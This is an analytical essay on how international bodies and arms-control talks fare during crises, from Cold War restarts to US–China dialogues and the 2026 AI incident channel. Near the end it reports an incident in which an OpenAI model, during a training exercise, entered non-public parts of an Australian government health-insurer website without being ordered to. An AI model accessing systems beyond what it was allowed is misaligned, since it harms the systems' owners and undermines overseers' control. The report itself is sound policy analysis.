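A permanent staff helps an international body keep working through a crisis, because its people do not need a new invitation each year. The International Atomic Energy Agency's director, Rafael Grossi, led a team to Zaporizhzhia on 1 September 2022, six days after the treaty review had collapsed over the same plant, and left experts there. But the Arctic Council froze even though it has had a permanent secretariat in Tromsø since 2013, because the staff could not hold meetings that its members would not attend.

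A monitoring station sends its data automatically, so like a hotline it keeps running until somebody decides to stop it. Stopping it would draw attention to whatever the country might be hiding. Russia also receives data from the stations in other countries. These protections are limited, since some Russian stations stopped sending data in 2019.

Physical interdependence is the strongest protection for cooperation, at least when a break would do immediate damage. The Space Station had seven people on board in 2022, and neither side could run it alone for long. Europe's Mars rover also depended on Russia, but it was still on the ground and could wait for another rocket, and Europe ended that partnership. CERN needed its Russian partners least, because its accelerator could operate without them.

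A voting rule that no single state can block keeps a body working, but members can also use it to push another member out. In early March 2022 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board voted 26 to 2, with Russia and China against, to condemn Russia's actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites, and then continued its work. CERN's council could end its ties with Russia because Russia had no vote there. In a consensus body, Russia can veto any criticism of itself, so other members can protest only by boycotting meetings or by criticizing Russia during their speaking time. They boycotted meetings of the Arctic Council and used their speaking time in the talks on autonomous weapons.

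These features are only part of the explanation. The bodies that kept working were also useful to Russia, which had little to gain from stopping the data or abandoning its cosmonauts' only space station. Governments probably built automatic and interdependent arrangements where their interests already overlapped. The structure still adds a delay, because an angry minister in March 2022 had to take a damaging step to stop the work, while in the Arctic Council he only had to miss meetings.

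### The case for and against a boycott

Supporters of the boycotts argue that normal relations are a benefit an aggressor should lose. A Russian chairman opening an Arctic meeting in the spring of 2022 would have suggested to audiences at home that the invasion had no consequences for his country. President Johnson had the same worry in 1968, when he cancelled the summit announcement. Supporters also cite a duty to the victim. Ukraine is an associate member of CERN, and its physicists would have had to share projects with institutions of the state that was bombing their universities. In the war's second week, well over a hundred Russian university rectors signed a statement supporting it.

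No boycott ended the war. The Arctic pause and the CERN decision were weak as a means of pressure, since Russia's government cared much more about Ukraine than about either. They are easier to defend as a refusal to take part.

The Arctic boycott largely harmed the science. Russia has about half of the Arctic coastline, and the other seven Arctic countries cannot measure what happens there. *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change* (López-Blanco et al., 2024) compared the main network of Arctic research stations with and without its Russian members. Leaving out the Russian stations distorted the network's picture of Arctic conditions, in some respects by as much as the change that climate models predict by the end of the century.

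Moscow has a different complaint. In Sputnik's *West's Actions Seriously Harm Arctic Council* (2026), a Russian diplomat says the freeze damages the Council's effectiveness and authority. Sputnik is state media, and Russia could have removed the cause of the freeze by withdrawing its troops. But Kommersant also notes that other countries increasingly doubt the Council's exclusive role in the region, and that kind of authority is slow to return.

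The Arctic Council's later steps suggest a reasonable compromise, in which ministers protest by refusing to meet while specialists keep exchanging measurements. The seven boycotting states took two years to reach this arrangement, and could have reached it in a week if they had agreed on a rule beforehand.

### Where the autonomous weapons talks stand

Most governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. In November 2024 a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, backed a resolution on the subject by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions (Human Rights Watch (2024)). A year later, another resolution passed by 156 to 5 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These resolutions are not binding. The United States and Russia both opposed two others on military AI that the committee approved the same day (Klare (2025), *U.S.,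 Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

The experts in Geneva had been working since 2023 under a mandate, reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". In September 2026 they agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons and some basic principles, according to Burkhalter's *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*. Austria, Brazil and five other countries then proposed that the review conference in November open negotiations on a binding protocol.

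The conference nearly failed to start. In the week before it, two smaller meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day, and that their session stop if any state objected to a statement as political. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Ireland called this "a prospective veto" and that the United States also objected. On the opening day, 16 November, Russia also blocked the main conference's agenda (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026).

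Washington and Moscow were closer to each other on substance. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war were enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, 21 November, the draft still committed the parties to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three both phrases were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

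The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The step is small because, although the experts may now draft an actual instrument and not just its elements, any party can still block the result. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

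Campaigners want to move negotiations on autonomous weapons to another forum, and the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway to prepare a parallel process. The precedent is the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which willing governments negotiated in 1997 outside the consensus rule. With no country able to veto the text, they finished within a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way would probably start without them too.

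## How talks restarted

An international body with its own staff can keep working through a war, but talks between two governments resume only when both decide to hold them. The Cold War interruptions lasted between nine months and two and a half years. The one that began in 2022 has already lasted far longer.

| Interruption | Next talks | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Czechoslovakia, 20 August 1968 | SALT, 17 November 1969 | 15 months |
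| Invasion of Afghanistan, late December 1979 | Preliminary talks on medium-range missiles, October 1980 | Over 9 months |
| | Full INF talks, 30 November 1981 | 23 months |
| | START, 29 June 1982 | 30 months |
| Soviet walkout, 23 November 1983 | Nuclear and Space Talks, 12 March 1985 | 15½ months |
| US suspension of the strategic stability dialogue, February 2022 | None by early December 2026 | Over 57 months |

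The two governments had never negotiated on medium-range missiles before 1980, so the entries for 1980 and 1981 are not strictly restarts. They held no talks on long-range weapons for three years after signing SALT II in June 1979.

### New presidents and slow starts

On 20 January 1969, five months after the invasion and the day Richard Nixon took office, the Soviet Foreign Ministry said it was willing to discuss limits on strategic arms, according to Russian Life (2007). Johnson's officials had prepared a negotiating position the previous summer, but Nixon ordered a new study and wanted progress on the Middle East and Vietnam before talks began. It was 11 June before Secretary of State William Rogers told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States could begin on 30 or 31 July, according to the State Department.

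Dobrynin saw Kissinger the same day. Kissinger (1969) reported in *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin* that the ambassador admired this careful order of business and said Moscow preferred dealing with planners. Dobrynin may just have been flattering him. Moscow then took more than four months to name a date. Its reasons are unclear, but it was fighting border skirmishes with China that year and may have been waiting for the US Senate's August vote on missile defences.

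On 20 October Dobrynin, who had brought Johnson the news of the invasion, handed Nixon a note proposing that the talks open in Helsinki on 17 November. Nixon preferred Vienna and said that Rogers had been told to point out Helsinki's drawbacks. Dobrynin replied that Rogers had only made a pun, "to hell with 'Sinki", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

The delay may have done lasting harm. Four days before the invasion, the United States had first test-flown two missiles that carried several separately targeted warheads. A ban on testing such missiles would have been easiest to agree on and verify then. By November 1969 the tests were well advanced, and SALT I did not limit these warheads. The Pentagon wanted the missiles badly, so talks in September 1968 might also have failed to stop them. Kissinger later said he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970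 about what such missiles would mean.

After invading Afghanistan, Moscow refused to discuss medium-range missiles unless NATO reversed its decision to deploy new ones. Brezhnev dropped the condition when the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, visited Moscow in the summer of 1980, which let him concede to a European guest rather than to Carter. American and Soviet officials met in Geneva for about a month from mid-October. Carter lost the election during the round, and Reagan's administration restarted the talks a year later.

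By then the two sides disagreed widely about which weapons to count. Moscow wanted to include about 250 British and French missiles and planes, and both countries refused, according to Time's *As anxious Europe watches, the U.S. and U.S.S.R. begin serious arms talks*. Cannizzo (1983) writes in *Deterrence, Defense, and Detente in the Grey Area* that negotiators on these weapons had to bargain with their own bureaucracies and allies before bargaining with the other side.

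Poland's government imposed martial law on 13 December 1981, two weeks after the INF talks opened. The first round continued until 17 December, according to HISTORY.com (2009), but in January Secretary of State Alexander Haig refused to set a date for START because of Poland. START opened in June with martial law still in force. The main change in between was the rapid growth of the American nuclear freeze movement, which made the lack of strategic arms talks a political problem for Reagan.

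Nixon and Reagan each took about ten months from inauguration to their first arms-control talks. In both cases the change of president lengthened the gap in talks.

### The return of 1984–85

On 16 January 1984, less than two months after the Soviet walkout, Reagan gave a conciliatory televised speech. He called for a better working relationship but made no new offer on missiles. The next day 35 governments opened a conference in Stockholm on reducing the risk of war in Europe through measures such as advance notice of military exercises. Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met there for five hours. They agreed to resume the talks on conventional forces in March, but Moscow still wanted the new American missiles removed before it would return to the INF talks.

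On 29 June Moscow proposed talks in Vienna on banning weapons in space. The proposal was aimed mainly at Reagan's missile-defence programme. Washington accepted the same day and said it would also raise offensive missiles. Moscow called this an unacceptable condition, and the Vienna talks never took place. But the exchange showed that Moscow wanted limits on space weapons and that Washington would discuss them if Moscow discussed offensive missiles.

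At the United Nations in September, Reagan proposed a common framework for all these subjects, and Gromyko visited the White House four days later. On 22 November, two weeks after Reagan won re-election, the two governments announced that Shultz and Gromyko would meet in Geneva.

Reagan's *Instructions for the Shultz-Gromyko Meeting in Geneva* (1985) presented the American military build-up as the way to get Moscow to negotiate large reductions. The Heritage Foundation's *Protecting U.S. Interests at the Geneva Umbrella Talks* argued that Moscow had largely escaped the consequences of its walkout and put NATO on the defensive. *Time* expected the Americans to ask for large cuts in deployed Soviet missiles in return for cutbacks in American programmes still being tested, a trade that Moscow had long considered unfair.

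On 8 January 1985, Shultz and Gromyko agreed to a single set of talks, with separate groups for strategic weapons, medium-range missiles and space. All the questions were to be "considered and resolved in their interrelationship", so Moscow could hold up an agreement on missiles until it was satisfied about space. It could also call the talks entirely new and so avoid returning to the ones it had left. The American missiles stayed in Europe. The talks opened on 12 March, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

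The formula that brought Moscow back to the talks then delayed agreement for two years. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped linking a deal on medium-range missiles to one on space weapons, and he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty that December. The change of Soviet leader helped to finish the negotiations but not to start them. The treaty abolished a class of missiles, which was more than either side had seriously expected in 1983, so the break in talks did no obvious harm to the result.

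### Did fear bring them back?

In November 1983, less than two weeks before the walkout, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence officers abroad already had orders to look for signs of a surprise attack, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported serious alarm in Moscow.

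How serious the 1983 war scare was remains in dispute. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not believed war was close. In 1990 a presidential advisory board criticised that conclusion in a secret report, released in 2015. The board thought the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. The historian Simon Miles, working from Warsaw Pact records, thinks later writers greatly exaggerated the danger.

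Reagan took Soviet fear seriously. He wrote in his diary on 18 November that Soviet leaders were "paranoid about being attacked" and that his government ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that the scare turned him towards conciliation, but he was already inclined to talk. He had met Dobrynin privately in February 1983 and had kept the INF talks going after the Soviets shot down the Korean airliner.

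Soviet leaders walked out of the Geneva talks 12 days after the exercise ended, so any fear it caused did not keep them negotiating. The scare may well have softened Reagan's January speech, but setting a date for a meeting took another ten months and an offer on space weapons.

### What the surviving channels contributed

Channels that survive a crisis can help restart talks sooner or improve the agreement that follows. The best evidence of either effect is that officials used the channels.

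| What survived | Did it shorten the gap? | Did it help the later agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson's negotiating papers, 1968 | No, Nixon ordered a new study | No clear evidence |
| Soviet embassy in Washington, 1968–69 | It carried the proposals, but neither side hurried | Yes, through Kissinger and Dobrynin |
| SALT limits, 1980 onwards | No evidence | Probably, by supplying definitions for START |
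| Standing Consultative Commission, 1980 and 1983 | No evidence | It clarified the ABM Treaty, but its effect on the INF Treaty is unknown |
| Hotline and naval talks, 1983 | No evidence | No evidence |
| Stockholm conference, 1984 | Yes for conventional forces, no for nuclear weapons | Probably, on inspections |
| Experienced negotiators, 1983–85 | No evidence | Probably |
| Launch notices and hotline, since 2022 | No | No agreement yet |

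The messages that led to each restart passed through ordinary diplomacy. Dobrynin delivered the date for SALT, Schmidt's visit cleared the way for the 1980 talks, and the two foreign ministers arranged the 1985 talks. Officers in the technical channels had narrow instructions and no authority to propose new negotiations.

Dobrynin's private line to Kissinger helped most once SALT was under way. Kissinger's *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* credits it with the May 1971 agreement on an approach to SALT, which broke a long stalemate. Gerard Smith, who led the official American delegation, complained that Kissinger had bargained without expert help and left the treatment of submarine missiles unclear. The private line probably sped up SALT I but weakened its limits on submarines.

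In September 1986 states at the Stockholm conference agreed to let one another inspect their military exercises, with no right of refusal. Moscow had never before accepted such inspections on its own territory. The INF Treaty, signed 15 months later, allowed inspectors into missile sites. Gorbachev's wider change of policy may explain both steps, but by the time of the treaty Soviet officials had at least worked out how to admit foreign inspectors.

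Some of the negotiators returned too. Viktor Karpov, who had led the Soviet START team, headed the whole Soviet delegation in 1985, and Yuli Kvitsinsky led the group on space. Paul Nitze had exceeded his authority in 1982, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, by working out the private compromise with Kvitsinsky, but he kept his job and went to Geneva with Shultz in January 1985. These men already knew the subject, but the final treaty bore little resemblance to the 1982 compromise, so their earlier bargaining saved less time than it might have.

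### The restart that has not come

Since Trump returned to office in January 2025, American and Russian leaders have both said they want nuclear talks, but they have not held any. In June 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Moscow had noticed American signals about discussing strategic stability, possibly between the two countries alone. But he said, according to the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, that a full dialogue would require a change in American policy towards Russia, among other things.

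During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, Trump called for three-way talks with Russia and China, according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would need long work by experts, DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reported. Three weeks later Ryabkov said Russia and the US had only occasional contacts at events such as the UN General Assembly. He thought meetings of the five recognised nuclear powers, which France currently coordinates, might provide a few more, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva.

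Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The fourth repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, also reported the nuclear pledge and judged that Trump's Asian trip produced few tangible victories.

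The Arms Control Association points out that the declaration is weaker than one the same three countries made with Britain and France in January 2022, which also stated the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after that statement, so such wording is a poor guide to what follows. The day after Shenzhen, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or with Beijing as well, though the summit might bring detailed discussion closer, according to Kommersant. He also thought it rash to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapon were appearing. Moscow had similarly insisted on discussing space in 1984. By early December no negotiations had followed.

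The conditions that usually explain a restart have all been present in the years since 2022, but they have not been enough to restart talks. The United States has a new president, and Putin made an offer in September 2025. The possibility that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine alarmed both governments in 2022, and the hotline and launch notices still work.

In 1984 each side wanted something that the other could give in negotiations. Moscow wanted limits on American missile defences, and Washington wanted fewer Soviet missiles. In 2026 Washington wants a treaty that includes China, which Russia cannot deliver, and China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. Moscow wants a broad change in American policy, which arms negotiators cannot deliver either. Moscow also says that a treaty with China should include Britain and France. It had demanded their inclusion in 1981, but Gorbachev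 dropped the demand in 1986 to get an agreement on medium-range missiles.

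## US–China official dialogues, from the 1999 suspension to the AI talks

Disputes between the United States and China interrupt official talks rather than inspections or data exchanges, because the two countries have never signed a treaty limiting each other's weapons. Since 1999, China has several times responded to an American action by publishing a list of official dialogues it was cutting off, and has then let them resume one at a time.

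### Belgrade and Hainan

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government blamed outdated maps, an explanation few people in Beijing believed. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, who did not take the call until 14 May. By then the Chinese Foreign Ministry had announced that, in response to the bombing, it was postponing high-level military contacts and consultations on arms control and non-proliferation, and suspending the dialogue on human rights.

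China also broke off negotiations on joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), though it did not put them on the list. The WTO talks resumed first, after Clinton and Jiang met in Auckland in September, and the two sides reached a deal in November. The human rights dialogue did not resume until October 2001. China badly wanted to join the WTO but only tolerated Washington raising human rights.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days. The American ambassador spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, later said that it can be hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone when very difficult issues arise.

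This time Washington restricted military contacts. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld required his department's approval for each one, and the two countries did not hold formal defence talks again until December 2002. One channel stayed open because both sides found it useful. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, officers from both countries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They held a special session in Beijing on 18 April 2001, a week after China released the crew. The Americans wanted their plane back, and the Chinese wanted the surveillance flights to end. China returned the plane in pieces in July, and the United States continued the flights.

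### Taiwan

Most later suspensions concerned Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. China froze military contacts for nearly five months after an American arms sale to the island in October 2008, and for most of 2010 after another sale that January. It reacted more mildly to a third sale in September 2011, and the annual defence talks went ahead that December.

China's longest list of cancelled and suspended contacts came after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. On 5 August, China's Foreign Ministry cancelled three military items: a planned talk between the commanders whose forces face each other in the western Pacific, the yearly defence policy talks, and the military maritime meetings. It suspended five civilian ones, covering climate change, drugs, the return of illegal migrants, legal help in criminal cases and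 cross-border crime. It did not cut embassy or economic contacts, and the two countries' defence ministers still met in Cambodia that November.

| Channel | Cut | Back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on joining the World Trade Organization | May 1999 | September 1999 | 4 months |
| High-level military contacts | May 1999 | January 2000 | 8 months |
| Arms control and non-proliferation | May 1999 | July 2000 | 14 months |
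| Human rights | May 1999 | October 2001 | 29 months |
| Formal defence talks (cut by Washington) | April 2001 | December 2002 | 20 months |
| Climate change | August 2022 | November 2022 | 3 months |
| Defence policy talks | August 2022 | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Drugs | August 2022 | January 2024 | 18 months |
| Military maritime talks | August 2022 | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Return of illegal migrants | August 2022 | June 2024 | 23 months |
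| Theatre commanders | August 2022 | September 2024 | 25 months |
| Arms control and non-proliferation | July 2024 | Not clearly restored by December 2026 | Over 28 months |

Legal help and work against cross-border crime resumed piecemeal, and it is hard to put a date on either.

Presidents restored most of the suspended dialogues when they met. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping revived the climate talks in Bali in November 2022 and, a year later at Woodside, near San Francisco, agreed to resume the military talks. A government can also win concessions by resuming a channel the other side wants. When Beijing agreed at Woodside to work on drugs again, Washington lifted trade restrictions on a forensic institute of the Chinese police.

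The arms-control consultations were especially short-lived. American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023, for the first time in almost five years. On 17 July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry said it had suspended discussions on a new round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department complained that China was following Russia's lead in holding arms control hostage to other disputes. But some communication continued. In September China notified Washington before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, although no treaty required it to do so. Like Russia before the Oreshnik launch two months later, China presumably did not want its missile mistaken for an attack.

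### The call in February 2023

A Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in early February 2023. The United States called it a spy balloon, and China said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing on 3 February, and an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina the next day. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused. Its Defence Ministry said five days later that it had refused because the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

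The line itself worked, as it had since the two defence ministries set it up in 2008, so the episode is weak evidence that better equipment is needed. The two governments also stayed in touch. Blinken met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Munich two weeks later. Contact between the defence ministers took longer to resume, partly because Washington had sanctioned Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, in 2018 and did not lift the sanctions. Austin did not speak to a Chinese defence minister again until April 2024, after Li had lost his job.

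### A safety device or a reward

American officials usually describe these channels as safety measures. On that view, a hotline or a meeting about dangerous manoeuvres matters most when relations are worst, so it makes little sense to cut it in a crisis. Chinese officials more often treat dialogue as something that good relations make possible. In their view, US arms sales to Taiwan damage the relationship, and continuing the talks would suggest that the damage was acceptable.

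China also has a military reason for its position. American and Chinese forces meet near China's coast and rarely near America's, so rules that make these encounters safer also make it easier for the United States to keep sending ships and aircraft. American officials have heard Chinese counterparts compare crisis rules to seat belts for speeding drivers. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu said the way to avoid accidents was for other countries' warships and planes to stay away.

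The US–China maritime talks have been much more fragile than the American and Soviet navies' Incidents at Sea meetings, which protected crews on both sides, partly because Beijing thinks the talks mainly protect Americans. However, the only person who died in the 2001 mid-air collision was Chinese.

Neither view is exclusive to one country. Washington froze high-level military contacts for four years after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, and it cut military contacts again in 2001. Blinken's postponed trip was also a penalty in the ordinary sense of the word.

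The silences may also occur because nobody on the Chinese side has permission to speak. An officer who answers in the first hours of a crisis, before the party leadership has settled its position, risks saying something the leadership will disown. That would fit the five or six days Jiang waited in 1999 and the hours the ambassador lost in 2001. It fits 2023 less well, since the ministry gave a political reason and kept refusing. A promise to answer a warning line helps only against deliberate refusal, not when officers lack permission to speak.

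The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years from autumn 2021, more than in the previous decade. The loss of the maritime talks after Pelosi's visit cannot have started this increase, which began almost a year earlier. Intercepts then dropped sharply around the time of the Woodside summit, before the maritime officers had met again. Orders from China's leaders seem to explain both the rise and the drop better than changes in the talks do.

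### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside that their governments would hold talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The delegations issued no joint text, and their different expectations of the agenda probably made one harder to agree on.

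In the same months, each country supported the other's first AI resolution at the UN General Assembly. The resolutions, on safe systems and on helping poorer countries, were general and non-binding.

The more important result came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Chinese officials published the same point. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so an AI system could still warn of an incoming attack, recommend targets or transmit the launch order. Neither side has to prove that it is complying. The statement may still be useful, because each government has now publicly told its own officers that humans must control that decision.

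The Lima statement came four months after China suspended the arms-control consultations. Beijing was still refusing to discuss nuclear weapons with the State Department when Xi reached an agreement about them with the American president. Xi could make the statement himself, at a summit he wanted, without any military concession. In the consultations, American officials would have questioned their Chinese counterparts about the growth of China's arsenal.

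### Twenty-eight months without AI talks

The second round of AI talks did not happen, and the next official session was in New York on 20 September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, calls the gap a freeze, but no crisis caused it. China suspended the arms-control consultations in July 2024, yet in August it still told Biden's national security adviser that a second AI round could take place at a suitable time.

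The change of administration explains more. Trump took office in January 2025, and 20 of the 28 months fall in his term. In February his government refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, which China signed. By April the two countries had raised tariffs on each other above 100 per cent, and their negotiators spent the rest of the year repairing trade relations. Nixon and Reagan each began their first arms-control talks about ten months after inauguration, and Trump took twice as long to begin talks on AI.

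In the eight months between the Geneva talks and the end of Biden's term, both governments had the officials and, by their own account, the intention to meet again. But Geneva had produced little to follow up, and an American election was coming. Bilateral dialogues have often lapsed this way, because a new administration has no particular obligation to continue its predecessor's meetings. Obama's yearly Strategic and Economic Dialogue, with its large delegations, ended with his presidency. Trump replaced it in 2017 with four new forums, which were mostly inactive within two years.

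### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to hold intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and might begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after eighteen weeks.

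The visit also produced a new official description of the relationship as a "constructive" one of "strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by it. Washington presented a set of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine. In September Wang Yi explained that the doctrine included respect for the other side's "core interests and major concerns", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Taiwan is first on China's list of core interests, so under Beijing's description, an arms sale to Taiwan could be said to violate the relationship that the AI dialogue belongs to.

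Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva meeting, but trade negotiators took over the work in 2026. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai saw a practical reason for the change, since the trade teams already met often and their channel was fairly stable. They also expected the change to pull the AI talks towards export controls.

He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade delegation, met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave AI a single sentence after three paragraphs on trade. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry described the AI discussion as the first under the trade consultation mechanism, held during the mechanism's eighth round. The Americans proposed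 a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security.

Xi arrived in Washington three days later. On 25 September, the day the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that there seemed to be no formal agreement on AI. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (the AI incident channel).

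The Chinese text, published the next day, is nearly identical to the White House's but differs in two places. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows the differences side by side. The Chinese text calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" rather than the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and promises the next exchange "in November 2026" rather than "by November 2026". The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, super intelligence, but Chinese officials continued to say AI.

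ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both sides also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. So the AI incident channel and the military one are to be separate, though an AI system that attacked a military network would presumably concern both.

Lonergan argues that none of this is arms control, because the dialogue and the channel limit nothing and have no means of verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less likely to escalate. That seems right. Because the September agreement sets no limits, it is easier to keep than an arms control agreement would be, but each side also has less to lose by dropping it.

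The Trump administration was cautious about how far the talks might go. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

### What counts as an incident, and who answers

Neither government has explained the purpose of the AI incident channel in enough detail for an official to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out on the first day that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*,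 2026). On the eve of the Shenzhen summit, Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, still described the channel as something the presidents might discuss establishing.

An incident in June 2026 shows why the definition is awkward. During an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a website run by Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The incident affected a third country, the model belonged to a private company, and nobody had ordered an attack. An American official could reasonably conclude that Beijing didn't need to hear about it, while a Chinese official could just as reasonably want to know that an American model had broken into a government system by itself.

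The two governments may mean different things by a security risk. Lonergan observes that China worries about AI's effect on the security of its regime and party as well as on international security. Chinese officials might see a model that spread political material inside China as a serious incident, while American officials might see it as free speech.

A nuclear launch notice avoids these problems because a launch is easy to recognise and the sender knows about it beforehand. A company's engineers will often be the first to notice an AI incident, and they may need days to work out what happened. The hardest case is an AI system that interferes with nuclear command networks. Participants in one unofficial dialogue warned that this might leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*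 (2026)).

Responsibility is also unclear at the top. Bessent speaks for the American side and He led the Chinese team in New York, but neither government has publicly named a head of the dialogue. China's Foreign Ministry announced the September agreement, while its Commerce Ministry treats the talks as part of its trade consultations. A finance minister suits a dialogue tied to tariff negotiations but is an odd choice for handling an urgent overnight warning.

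### Chip controls and Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He told his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences.

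On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later as planned, and talked for an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer communication on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control.

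Bessent gave a more specific account in a television interview the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". A moment later he described the agreement as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second promise is narrower. A drone that picks its own target would break the first but may well comply with the second, since a single drone strike would not normally count as a major operation.

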